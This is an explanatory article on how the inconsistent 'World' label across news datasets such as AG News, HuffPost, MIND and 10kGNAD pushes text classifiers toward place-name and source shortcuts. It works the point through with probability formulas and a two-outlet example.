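# Ambiguous category labels and geographic shortcuts in text classifiers

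## How can a classifier learn the wrong thing from its labels?

A text classifier is a model that assigns each text one category from a list. Examples include spam filters and systems that sort news by topic or flag abusive comments. Developers build a classifier from examples, each consisting of a text and a label, the category recorded for that text. AG News, a standard collection of such examples, contains 127,600 headlines with short descriptions, divided equally among World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. It dates from 2015, and researchers still use it. *ISBC* (2026), a paper on turning texts into short binary codes, uses the whole collection for its news analyses.

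The labels Sports, Business and Sci/Tech each name a topic, but "World" usually means that the story comes from outside the publisher's own country. A report on a budget vote in London can therefore be Politics at one outlet and World at another. A classifier trained on both outlets sees the same kind of story labeled two ways, and it may learn to rely on place names instead of the subject of the text. This can happen even when the software works as designed, because training measures how well the classifier's predictions match the labels.

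### What training rewards

*Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (Maheshwari and Raina, 2026) describes the usual design, in which categories are only numbered slots. A category's name, such as "World", plays no part in training, so the model learns about the category only from the examples labeled with its number.

For each training text the model produces a probability for every category, and these probabilities add up to one. The standard measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. A model that gives the recorded label a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of 0.69; at 0.9 the loss is 0.11. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, written θ, to make the average loss over all N examples as small as possible:

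$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here x is a text and y its label. The formula has no term for the reason behind a prediction, so using any feature of the text that helps predict the label will lower the loss, even if that feature is unrelated to the task the developers intended.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but does not reflect the intended task. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, which depends on what both sentences say. In a sample balanced across the three labels, 53% of the pairs with "never" or another negation word in the second sentence were labeled "contradiction", while the share among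 the other pairs works out to about 28%. The odds ratio, meaning the odds of a contradiction with such a word divided by the odds without one, was 2.86. (The paper's introduction gives this figure for "never" alone, but its detailed results give it for a list of 21 words.) A model can therefore do better than chance on contradictions by looking for negation and ignoring the first sentence.

Ravuru and Srivastava treat an attribute *a* as spuriously correlated with a label *y* when P(y | a) differs from P(y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. On its own, this definition would also cover the correlation between the word "goalkeeper" and the label Sports, which is unobjectionable. Calling a correlation spurious therefore also requires deciding what the task is, and for the label "World" that decision is open to dispute.

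A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns from a spurious correlation in its training data, and that works on familiar data but fails elsewhere. Finding such a correlation in the data does not prove that the model learned the shortcut, since it may have learned to classify texts without relying on the correlation.

Researchers had studied shortcut learning as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect before *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) brought these failures together under one name. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to his questioner's posture. Later work has tried to find shortcuts automatically and to train models that avoid them, but *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé et al., 2026) still describes ordinary training as prone to exploit cues such as dialect markers.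 An alternative method rejected the shortcuts in that paper's experiments.

### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Developers normally set aside a random part of their examples, train on the rest, and measure how often the model is right on the part it has not seen. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training texts, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split gives the test examples the same correlations as the training examples.

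Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem, in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore solve the problem using at least three features: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three work on test pictures with the same layout, so a high score there doesn't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position.

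The network learned position rather than shape partly because the loss provides little pressure to keep learning once a simple predictor predicts the labels well, and partly because the usual training procedure favours simple functions. The model's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because it applies the same filters across the whole picture.

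Real benchmarks have the same weakness. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, which researchers use to test whether models can recognise 16 types of document. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%. However, most of the pages bear an identification code stamped on them during the litigation, and documents of the same type tend to have neighbouring numbers. A classifier given only information about these codes reached 69% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. Erasing the codes lowered a leading model's accuracy by 11 points.

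Larson and Leach also tested models on documents of the same types from other sources. Models that used only the page image lost up to 28 points, while models that used the text lost 3 or 4. The new documents were also more recent and mostly created digitally, so the stamped codes cannot be the only cause of the drop. Erasing the codes is a cleaner test of their effect because it changes nothing else.

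A medical case that Geirhos and colleagues recount is closer to the situation in news. A model detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there. To check whether a news classifier similarly uses an article's source to predict its label, researchers can run a held-out source test, which uses articles from outlets absent from its training data.

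Overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on a particular class, so researchers report scores for each class. Recall is the share of texts in a class that the classifier labels correctly. Precision is the share of its predictions for that class that are correct. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes.

Larson and Leach tested their duplicate-page detector on pairs they had judged by hand. Every duplicate it reported was genuine, a precision of 100%, but it found only 82.9% of the duplicates, which gives an F1 of 90.6%. Macro-F1 counts small and large classes equally, but because it is an average, it can change little when one class gets much worse. With ten classes, if the F1 for "World" fell from 0.9 to 0.4 and the other nine stayed the same, macro-F1 would drop by only 0.05.

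### Where news labels come from

The labels in a news dataset are usually editorial section labels, which record the section where the publisher placed each story rather than a reader's judgement of what it was about. Dataset makers copy these sections because publishers have already sorted their stories, and having people read a few hundred thousand of them is expensive.

*News Category Dataset* (Misra, 2022) presents 210,294 headlines from HuffPost. Misra used a script to collect them from the site's archive, along with each article's summary, authors, date and the category in which HuffPost had published it. Dropping the categories with fewer than 1,000 articles left 42, including "Arts" (1,509 articles), "Arts & Culture" (1,339) and "Culture & Arts" (1,074). No reader judging by topic would separate these three, which probably exist because the site renamed or reorganised its sections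 over the decade. A classifier trained on all 42 labels must still distinguish them, and its answer is counted as an error if it picks a different one of the three from the one HuffPost used.

Researchers who combine several publishers may also have to reconcile their category names. In *Breaking the News*, a study of headlines, Reis, Benevenuto and colleagues (2015) took topics for the BBC, the Daily Mail and the New York Times from the articles' web addresses, where a word such as "sports" marks the section. For Reuters, they used the categories of its archive. They then standardised some of the names to compare the outlets. "World" was the largest category at all four, but its share was 26.8% at the BBC, 36.4% at the New York Times, 64.3% at Reuters and 69.2% at the Daily Mail.

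Some of that spread must come from what the outlets cover, and some from how the stories were collected, since the Reuters stories came only from its "Top News". The percentages don't show how much comes from different rules for filing a story. Rough topics may have been good enough for Reis and colleagues, who wanted to compare the sentiment of headlines. But anyone who trained a classifier on the merged column would be treating four sections as one category because they share a name.

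An editor chooses a story's section based on where that outlet's readers will look for it, so the label depends on who those readers are. Section labels are still useful because professionals assign them, they are free to collect, and they may be quite consistent within one outlet.

### Wrong, vague and source-dependent labels

Labels can mislead a classifier in several ways, which call for different remedies. The simplest is a mistake that the annotator would take back. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to identify such mistakes. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs, using the same three labels as MNLI, and wrote a reason for each choice. At least a month later, they judged everyone's reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still endorsed their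 own reason for it.

According to the first sentence of one pair, little effort went into converting the inhabitants of Asia despite the Jesuit presence there, and according to the second, that presence had helped convert them. One annotator marked the second sentence as following from the first, but the reason given was about a speaker who does not understand, and neither sentence contains such a speaker. All four annotators, including the one who had written the reason, rejected it, so the label was wrong and should be corrected.

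A label is vague when competent annotators have good reasons to disagree about it. In the tobacco documents, scanned cheques appear under both "budget" and "invoice". Either choice is defensible, and the dataset has no official definitions that would settle it. Larson and Leach therefore wrote their own, and assigned cheques to "budget" because they were more common there (8.8% of the budget pages in their sample, against 3.8% of the invoices).

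This sort of disagreement persists even after careful checking. After the annotators in the sentence-pair study withdrew their own errors, the 500 pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels each (749 in total). Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew the pairs from a collection chosen for disagreement, so the rate elsewhere is probably lower. The remedy for a vague label is to define it more precisely or to let annotators record more than one answer.

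A source-dependent label has the same name in different sources, but the rule for assigning it differs. Each source may apply its own rule without error. Jalocha, Schmidt and Michelsen (2025), in *Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER*, encountered this when they merged four datasets that label names in computer security reports. CyNER labels the codenames of hacker groups as "Malware", while AttackER classes such groups as threat actors, which the merged scheme puts under "Organization". A model trained on CyNER therefore marked the group MuddyWater as malware, which was correct under CyNER's rule but wrong under AttackER's.

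The model trained on all four datasets did worse on each of them than a model trained on that dataset alone, with F1 lower by 0.06 to 0.11, even though more data normally helps. Jalocha and colleagues attribute this to the conflicting annotations but say other effects of training may have contributed. The datasets also differ in how long a phrase they mark and whether they mark generic terms, so the drop in F1 does not isolate the effect of conflicting labels for names. The problem also occurs outside security reports. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a study of models for moderating harmful content, describes inconsistent definitions and categories as an obstacle to combining hate-speech datasets.

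"World" is a source-dependent label. Maheshwari and Raina removed it from their training data because its meaning shifted between regional news sources. If the BBC files the London budget vote under Politics and the New York Times files it under World, both labels are correct under their outlet's own rules, so proofreading would not have solved the problem. Each rule may also be clear enough that two editors at the same paper would agree on every story.

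Concept shift occurs when the probability of a label given the text, P(y | x), differs from one source to another. In covariate shift, the texts change but the rule for labelling them stays the same. Both can happen at once when a news classifier is applied to a new outlet. The classifier may then score badly because it learned a shortcut, or because the new outlet would have labelled the same story differently.

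## What does "World" mean in different news datasets?

News datasets seldom define their labels, so readers have to infer what "World" means from the other labels and from the stories filed under it. Three meanings recur. "World" can mean foreign news, which covers events outside the country the publisher treats as domestic. It can mean international affairs as a subject, such as diplomacy, wars and treaties. It can also be a catch-all for stories that fit no other category.

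Peace talks between two distant countries are "World" in all of these senses, but other stories fit only some of them. For a British outlet, a burglary in Lyon is foreign news but hardly international affairs. A House of Commons debate about a treaty is international affairs, even though it happens at home. The resignation of a British drug regulator is neither, and would be labeled "World" only if no other category fit better.

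The table compares four datasets. Besides AG News and the HuffPost collection, it includes MIND, which Microsoft released for news recommendation research, and 10kGNAD, a set of 10,273 German-language articles from the Austrian newspaper DER Standard. The last column is an interpretation based on label names and sample stories.

| Dataset | Home country | Label names | What the label appears to mean |
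|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | None: more than 2,000 sources | World, Sports, Business, Sci/Tech | A mixture of foreign news, international affairs and domestic politics, which has no label of its own |
| HuffPost | United States | 42 labels, including World News, Politics and U.S. News | News from outside the United States |
| MIND | None stated, but the subcategories suggest the United States | Topics such as sports, finance and travel, beside "news", "middleeast" and "northamerica" | "middleeast" and "northamerica" name regions; "newsworld", a subcategory of "news", seems to mean foreign news |
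| 10kGNAD | Austria | Web, Panorama, International, Wirtschaft (business), Sport, Inland (domestic), Etat (media), Wissenschaft (science), Kultur (culture) | "International" is the foreign counterpart of "Inland" |

### AG News has no place for politics

AG News comes from a larger corpus of articles that an academic news search engine called ComeToMyHead gathered over more than a year, according to TensorFlow's catalogue of datasets. *MN-DS* (Petukhova and Fachada, 2022) lists the corpus's 13 categories, which include "world", "U.S.", "Europe" and "Italia" as well as topics such as business and health. Another category, "top news", describes a story's prominence rather than its subject. *MN-DS* criticises the overlaps between categories (an Italian story belongs under both "Italia" and "Europe") and the lack of any description of them.

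Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, turned this corpus into the benchmark by keeping its four largest categories. An early version of their paper, *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), lists 81,456 articles for World, 62,163 for Sports, 56,656 for Business and 41,194 for Sci/Tech, out of 496,835. This left out just over half of the corpus, including everything under "U.S." and "Europe". Zhang and colleagues then drew the benchmark's articles at random from the four categories they had kept.

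Neither the 13 categories nor the four included politics, so political stories fell under other labels. In the original corpus on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, a report about US House Republicans changing their party's rules is labeled "Top Stories". The benchmark labels some American politics "World". Examples on Hugging Face include a story about the resignation of the Food and Drug Administration's chief counsel and two about John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president in 2004. In one, Kerry attacks President Bush in a television advertisement, and in the other he uses Bush's own words against him.

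For an American outlet, the counsel's resignation is neither foreign news nor international affairs, so the catch-all meaning fits best. But that meaning doesn't explain why a report on a Canadian judo fighter's early exit from the Athens Olympics is also under World, when Sports was available. Perhaps the corpus kept the category from each outlet's feed, in which case nobody applied a single rule for World. A handful of rows is too few to tell whether this happened or how common domestic stories are in the class.

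AG News also makes the question harder to investigate because Zhang and colleagues kept only each article's title and description, so users cannot look up which outlet a World story came from. Some texts still contain "(AP)" or "(Reuters)", but those tags name the news agency that wrote the story, not necessarily the outlet that filed it. Antonio Gulli's original *AG corpus of news articles* does include the source, and it identifies each record by source, web address and category together, so the same article can appear more than once under different categories.

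Researchers word AG News's "World" label in different ways when they give the dataset to language models. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which turned existing datasets into written instructions, calls the class "World News" in some prompts and "World politics" in another. When the possible answers are kinds of people, the class becomes "Politician". *NatCat* (2020) replaces "world" with "international" because one of the methods it compares did not have "world" in its vocabulary.

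"World politics" and "international" both suggest a subject, whereas "World News" could cover a flood or a film festival. The idea that the label means international affairs therefore comes mostly from later users' interpretation, and the corpus provides no rule to confirm it.

Other users treat the class as general politics and public affairs. *PIAST* (2025), a paper on constructing prompts, includes a set of examples for AG News. The examples labeled World include an item about elections that will focus on healthcare and education reform, although it names no country, as well as items about a vaccination drive in remote villages and talks on trade agreements between Asia-Pacific nations. However, an item about a summit on trade and climate between the United States and China is labeled Business.

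In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024), researchers asked a language model what type of news an AG News item was, without listing the four labels in the question. The item reported that Kerry was in a "fighting mood" two months before the presidential election, and the model answered "Politics". That is a sensible answer, but no AG News label matches it.

### Home and abroad at HuffPost, DER Standard and Microsoft News

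HuffPost's categories are less ambiguous. Misra counts 35,602 headlines in Politics, the largest category, and 1,377 in U.S. News. Maheshwari and Raina list both "WORLD NEWS" and "POLITICS" among the original categories in their version of the data. World News is not among Misra's ten largest or ten smallest categories, so it must have between 1,509 and 5,992 headlines.

World News appears to mean foreign news, since domestic stories could go under Politics or U.S. News. The categories still overlap, since a story about an election in France is both politics and world news.

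DER Standard avoids this conflict by having no politics label. Austrian politics belongs under Inland and foreign politics under International. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 10k German News Articles Datasets*, professional forum moderators employed by the newspaper classified the articles. Every article has a path, such as Newsroom/Wirtschaft/Wirtschaftpolitik/Finanzmaerkte/Griechenlandkrise, and the dataset takes the second part as the label. This example is about the Greek debt crisis, but its label is Wirtschaft (business). Foreign business stories can therefore fall outside International, and presumably foreign sport and culture stories can too.

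10kGNAD omits authors' names so that a classifier cannot recognise a topic from the journalists who often write about it, but the articles still contain place names.

MIND is harder to assign to a home country. Microsoft collected its roughly 160,000 English articles from the logs of the Microsoft News website. *EB-NeRD* (2024) explains that the site aggregates stories from many publishers. MIND's top-level categories mix topics with places. Before training, Maheshwari and Raina removed "middleeast", "northamerica" and "news", along with "video", "kids" and "games", and kept topics such as health and travel.

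The subcategories under "news" are more informative. *Do you MIND?* (2023), a critique of the dataset, reports that "newsus" accounts for 47% of news items, "newspolitics" for 17% and "newsworld" for 8%. The subcategories seem to be arranged for American readers, but a story about American politics could go in at least three of them. In rows on Hugging Face, an item checking Donald Trump's claim about incomes is under "newsus" and one about Bernie Sanders attacking Michael Bloomberg is under "elections-2020-us", though both could have gone under "newspolitics". An item about the pope and married priests is under "newsworld", which fits if "world" means foreign news more than if it means international affairs.

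Similar divisions appear in other languages. *SERENGETI* (Adebara, Elmadany and colleagues, 2022) describes an Amharic dataset with classes for "international news", "politics" and just "news", which appears to be the catch-all. Its Swahili dataset has "local news" and "international" but no politics class, much like DER Standard. For Italian outlets, SmartData@PoliTO's *Published News URLs datasets and categorization scripts* warns that the foreign news section, "Esteri", may overlap with politics. What counts as foreign news can also be an editorial choice. The publisher behind the Korean dataset YNAT, for example, files North Korea under politics.

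Some news datasets have no "World" label. Maheshwari and Raina describe the BBC News Archive as having 2,225 articles under tech, business, sport, entertainment and politics, although "World" was the BBC's largest category in the headlines that Reis and colleagues collected. The archive's "politics" and HuffPost's "Politics" may be comparable in that both outlets put most foreign politics in another section, but the first is mainly about Westminster and the second about Washington.

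### The Hausa and Yorùbá headlines

The most explicit rule for "World" comes from two datasets of African news. For *Transfer Learning and Distant Supervision for Multilingual Transformer Models*, Hedderich, Adelani and colleagues (2020) collected Hausa headlines from the website of Voice of America (VOA), the American state broadcaster, and Yorùbá headlines from the BBC website. Both languages have tens of millions of speakers, many of them in Nigeria.

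Two native speakers labelled each set. The Yorùbá headlines have seven labels: Nigeria, Africa, World, Entertainment, Health, Sport and Politics. The Hausa set omits Sport and Entertainment because the researchers found few examples of either. After settling disagreements, they had 2,917 Hausa and 1,908 Yorùbá headlines.

The Politics label covered only Nigerian politics, so an election in Nigeria would be Politics, one in Ghana would be Africa, and one in Brazil would be World. The scheme was evidently clear to the annotators, who disagreed on just 7.5% of the Hausa headlines and 5.8% of the Yorùbá ones. It was centred on Nigeria, although the publishers are American and British. VOA's Hausa site was also centred on Nigeria, with sections for Nigeria, Africa, the United States, "the rest of the world" and health. The home country of a news service can thus be its audience's rather than its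 owner's.

Hedderich and colleagues also wrote rules to label headlines automatically, a technique known as distant supervision, and used the results as extra, less reliable training data. They compiled a list of terms for each label. The Nigeria list contained the country's states and cities and the names of agencies and organisations. The World list contained the world's countries, their capitals and major cities, and organisations concerned with world affairs.

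For a Yorùbá headline, the program took all single words and pairs of neighbouring words, counted how many were on each label's list, and chose the label with the most matches, breaking ties at random. If the World list included African countries, as "countries of the world" suggests, a headline whose only listed word was "Kenya" would match both Africa and World, and the program would choose between them at random.

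The Hausa program first checked each headline for words that determined its category on their own. *Cutar* (disease) made it Health. *Zaben* (election), the party names APC and PDP, or INEC, Nigeria's electoral commission, made it Politics. Words such as *buhari*, after the president at the time, and *kano*, a Nigerian city, made it Nigeria, and *kamaru* (Cameroon) made it Africa. If none of these words appeared, the program counted matches as it did for Yorùbá.

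Measured against the annotators' labels on the test headlines, the whole rule set reached an F1 of 48.5% for Hausa and 54.9% for Yorùbá. Precision was about 60% in both languages, and recall was 46.0% for Hausa and 53.7% for Yorùbá. These scores cover all the classes, and the paper gives no separate result for "World", so the list of countries and cities may have worked much better or much worse than the other lists.

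Unusually, place names are the written criterion for the World label here. The annotators could recognise a foreign story from its meaning, but the program could assign World only by finding a listed name. A model that learned from the automatic labels to look for country names would have learned the labelling rule accurately.

Hedderich and colleagues also tried training their models on AG News before the African headlines. This did not improve topic classification, and they suggest that mismatched labels may be the reason. They combined the two lists of labels, and "World" appears in both with different meanings. A story about a Nigerian election would probably be labeled World in AG News, which has no better label for it, but Politics in the African data. The experiment also switched from English to another language, so it does not isolate the effect of the labels.

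### One election in four outlets

Suppose a news agency reports on an election in the Indian state of Kerala, and four outlets publish the report. One is an invented Indian newspaper with sections called Politics and World. The others are HuffPost, DER Standard and VOA's Hausa service, the last two in translation. The table shows which label the report would probably get under each outlet's label set, and which it would probably get if the election were somewhere else. The VOA labels come from the Hausa dataset rather than the website's sections.

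| Outlet | Election in India | Election in the United States | Election in Austria | Election in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian newspaper | Politics | World | World | World |
| HuffPost | World News | Politics | World News | World News |
| DER Standard | International | International | Inland | International |
| VOA Hausa | World | World | World | Politics |

Each outlet treats a different one of the four elections as domestic. The report on the Indian election is labeled Politics at the Indian newspaper and some form of "World" at the other three outlets. A developer who combined the outlets' data would probably give these three labels a common name. Maheshwari and Raina, for instance, shortened HuffPost's "WORLD NEWS" to "World" when they prepared their data. The combined dataset would then contain the same report four times, labeled World three times and Politics once.

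In AG News, the report would probably be labeled World even if it came from the Indian newspaper, since the only other categories are sports, business and technology. In MIND, its top-level category would probably be "news", with "newsworld" below it, so a classifier trained on the top level would have neither a World nor a Politics label. The automatic rules for Hausa would also disagree with the Hausa annotators. If the headline contained *zaben*, the program would label it Politics before checking any list for India.

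## How does a shifting label push a classifier towards place names?

A developer who pools stories from several outlets usually gives the classifier only each text and its label, without the outlet's name. The classifier can then learn only how often each label goes with a given kind of text across the whole pool. This frequency blends the rules of all the outlets:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(y \mid x, s)\,P(s \mid x)$$

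As before, x is a text, y is its label and s is its source, here an outlet. P(y | x, s) is the probability that outlet s gives text x the label y, so it describes that outlet's filing rule. For an outlet that files its stories consistently, this is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the others. The equation weights each outlet's rule by P(s | x), the probability that a text like x came from outlet s. It follows from the basic laws of probability, so it holds for any pooled dataset, whatever classifier the developer trains on it.

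An outlet can also change its filing rule over time. *Cannot Predict Comment Volume of a News Article* (2020) found that outlets reorganise their categories periodically, and used the more stable labels in Google News instead.

By Bayes' rule, P(s | x) is proportional to P(s) × P(x | s), so it depends on how many stories each outlet supplied and how often the outlet covers the kind of story in question. A large outlet can therefore have the most influence on how the classifier labels a kind of story that the outlet rarely covers.

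### Two outlets with opposite rules

Suppose a developer pools 1,000 political stories from an American outlet and an Indian one. Every story is about either the United States or India. Each outlet devotes 70% of its stories to its own country and files those under Politics and the rest under World. The table shows the counts when the American outlet supplies 800 of the stories and when each outlet supplies 500.

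| Outlet | Story about | Label | Unequal pool (800 and 200) | Equal pool (500 and 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | United States | Politics | 560 | 350 |
| American | India | World | 240 | 150 |
| Indian | United States | World | 60 | 150 |
| Indian | India | Politics | 140 | 350 |

India is the subject of 30% of the American outlet's stories and 70% of the Indian outlet's. This difference in P(x | s) is called covariate shift. The outlets also label the same story differently, which is concept shift, a difference in P(y | x, s).

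The conflict arises because the two outlets label stories about India differently. The difference in coverage would do no harm here on its own. If the Indian outlet adopted the American outlet's rule, filing US stories under Politics and Indian ones under World, a classifier could get every label right from the place alone, however many stories each outlet supplied and whatever share of them concerned India.

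*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of an online textbook, illustrates concept shift with the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States. It also gives an extreme case in which every label flips while the texts stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from unlabeled texts.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses "label shift" for what other researchers call concept shift, while the textbook uses it for a change in how common each label is.

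### The best rule that cannot see the outlet

The unequal pool contains 380 stories about India, of which 240 come from the American outlet. So P(American outlet | India) is 240/380, or 63%, and P(Indian outlet | India) is 37%. The American outlet always labels these stories World and the Indian outlet never does, so the formula gives:

$$P(\text{World} \mid \text{India}) = 1 \times 0.63 + 0 \times 0.37 = 0.63$$

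For the 620 stories about the United States, the same calculation gives a 10% probability of World and 90% of Politics. If the classifier can use only the place, its best rule is to answer World for India and Politics for the United States.

This rule gets 800 of the 1,000 stories right. It scores 100% on the American outlet and 0% on the Indian one, because the classifier has learned the American outlet's geography and applies it to both outlets.

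Training rewards the rule even though it fails completely on one outlet. A model that ignores the text and always gives World a probability of 30% has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.61, and using the place lowers this to 0.45.

The usual test scores do little to reveal the problem. On a random test split with the same proportions, the classifier would score about 80% overall, with 80% recall for both Politics and World. A developer might blame careless labeling for the remaining errors, and would have to score the outlets separately to find that all the errors came from the Indian outlet.

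### When neither outlet dominates

The equal pool has 500 stories about each country, and 150 of each 500 are labeled World. The country no longer helps predict the label, since the probability of World is 30% for both. Always answering Politics scores 70%, while answering World for India and Politics for the United States scores 50%.

To do better, the classifier has to recognise the outlet and combine it with the place. It should label a story about India Politics if the text seems to come from the Indian outlet and World if it seems to come from the American one. A classifier that did this without error would score 100% in both pools.

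| Rule | Unequal pool | Equal pool | American outlet | Indian outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Politics | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| India means World, US means Politics | 80% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Recognise the outlet and combine it with the place | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With this 70/30 split of coverage, the place rule beats always answering Politics only if the American outlet supplies more than 70% of the stories. If it supplies less than 30%, the best place rule is the reverse, with India meaning Politics and the United States meaning World. Between these points, place can still change the classifier's probabilities. If the American outlet supplies 60% of the stories, the probability of World is 39% for India and 22% for the United States. The classifier would answer Politics for both, but with less confidence for India.

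Neither outlet changed its rule between the two pools, yet the probability that a story about India was labelled World fell from 63% to 30%. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* calls this source component shift, in which the sources stay the same but their proportions change. A classifier can therefore become out of date just because its users start sending it stories from a different mix of outlets.

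In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) call the underlying mistake aggregation bias: fitting one model to groups that have different P(y | x). The model can end up fitting the dominant group, or it can be suboptimal for every group. If the classifier cannot recognise the outlet, the unequal pool produces the first outcome and the equal pool produces the second. Balancing the outlets removes the advantage of the American outlet's geography, but the two outlets still follow different filing rules.

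### How much the missing outlet costs

In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) work out how much worse a classifier performs when its input doesn't include the source. "Posterior drift" is their name for concept shift strong enough that the best classifier differs substantially between sources.

They compare the best rule that uses only the text with the best rule that also uses the source. The difference between their error rates is at most the share of cases where the two rules disagree. It is at least that share after each disagreement is weighted by a margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels given the text and source.

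In the two-outlet example, each outlet always follows its rule, so the margin is always 1 and the upper and lower limits are equal. If the classifier can read only the place from the text, the two rules give different labels to the Indian outlet's 200 stories in the unequal pool, so not knowing the outlet lowers accuracy by exactly 20 percentage points. In the equal pool, the rules give different labels to the 300 World stories, and accuracy falls by 30 points.

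A second result shows that hiding the outlet creates a performance gap of at least γε/2, where γ is the smallest margin and ε is the probability that two sources, drawn independently from those that might have produced the same text, would require different labels. In the unequal pool, ε is about 0.29, so the gap is at least 14 points. The actual gap is 20 points, so the bound is loose, but it shows that more data from the same pool cannot close the gap while the outlet remains hidden.

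Zhu and colleagues also tested the effect on real disagreements. In one dataset, 1,481 people had rated the sentiment of 59,235 sentences on a five-point scale, and they often disagreed about the same sentence. A model trained on the sentences alone was right 49.1% of the time on the test set. Adding information about each rater, such as age and the region where they grew up, raised accuracy to 90.5%.

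The gain was much smaller for Amazon reviews, where the model predicted a reviewer's star rating. Adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. The benefit evidently depends on how much the sources' rules differ and how well the extra information reveals them. An outlet's name or home country should reveal much about its rule for World, but neither dataset contains news sections.

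### Place cues and source cues

A "World" label pooled from several outlets can encourage two shortcuts. A classifier may rely on place cues, words that show where a story happened, and apply the majority outlet's idea of home and abroad. It may also rely on source cues, features of the text that show who published it, which can let it reproduce the rule of each outlet in its training data. Source cues give it no sound basis for labeling stories from a new outlet.

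In the example, recognising the outlet doesn't help a classifier unless it also uses the place, since both outlets label 30% of their stories World. In the equal pool, a logistic regression with one weight for the place and one for the outlet would set both to zero. The model needs to represent the combination of place and outlet, which a neural network can learn to do.

Single phrases may also help indicate whether an article describes India from outside or from within. An American outlet might write "India's prime minister", while an Indian newspaper might write "the prime minister" and give sums in crore (tens of millions).

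In real collections, the outlet alone can help a classifier predict the label. More than two-thirds of the Daily Mail headlines that Reis and colleagues collected were labelled World, so a classifier that recognised the paper's style could get most of them right by always answering World.

*Hidden Covariate Shift* (2019) deliberately creates this kind of dependence in product reviews. In the training data, 80% of the reviews from one collection were positive, compared with 20% of those from another. A model that recognised only which collection a review came from could be right 80% of the time. In the target data, half the reviews from each collection were positive, so the same rule would be right 50% of the time.

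Removing an outlet's name from its texts may not remove the source cues. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a fake-news corpus in which all the genuine articles came from one news agency and the fake ones came from other publishers. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles, typically after a city at the start of the text. An opening such as "NEW DELHI (Reuters)" is therefore both a place cue and a source cue.

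Verma removed these openings and every other mention of the agency, along with duplicate articles and the subject field. The F1 score of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. When Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, the score was still 0.926. Verma attributes the remaining performance to editorial style spread across many words. Two mainstream newspapers are probably harder to tell apart than a news agency and a set of disreputable websites, so these figures do not show how well a classifier could recognise ordinary outlets.

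If both outlets print the same agency report word for word, the text contains no source cue. The classifier must then give both copies the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of them whenever the outlets' labels differ. If every text instead reveals its outlet, P(s | x) is 1 for that outlet and 0 for the rest, and the sum reduces to that outlet's own rule. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* notes more generally that sources confound the prediction less when they are easy to tell apart.

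That advantage lasts only while the sources stay the same. Suppose a classifier trained on the equal pool identifies the Indian outlet partly by its British spelling, and a developer then applies it to a London newspaper. The classifier may mistake the newspaper for the Indian outlet and label its stories about India as Politics, although the newspaper files them under World. A random test split of the original pool would not reveal this error, since the classifier could score 100% on that split.

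Some place cues predict the same label for every outlet in the pool. If the American and Indian outlets also covered Brazil, both would file those stories under World, so "Brazil means World" would always be right and recognising the outlet would add nothing. The rule would fail only on stories from a Brazilian newspaper, so scoring the American and Indian outlets separately would not expose it.

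A classifier trained on a pooled dataset does not always depend on the dataset's largest publisher. *FrenchNews-7* (2026), a benchmark for sorting French news into seven categories, took 37.8% of its training articles from Le Monde. Its classifier learned category boundaries that did not depend on the publisher, including when the researchers artificially balanced the training data. They count this as evidence against reliance on Le Monde's house style. But if the outlets all treat France as home, they have little reason to disagree about what is foreign, so recognising the publisher would help the classifier less than in the two-outlet example.

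### Why a mixed category favours a list of places

Place names can be useful to a classifier even when all the stories come from one outlet and its filing rule never changes. Most category labels group stories with a shared vocabulary. Sports stories, for example, mention matches, coaches and scores, so a classifier can recognise many of them from a fairly small set of words. But "World" may collect stories on many subjects that share little except a foreign setting.

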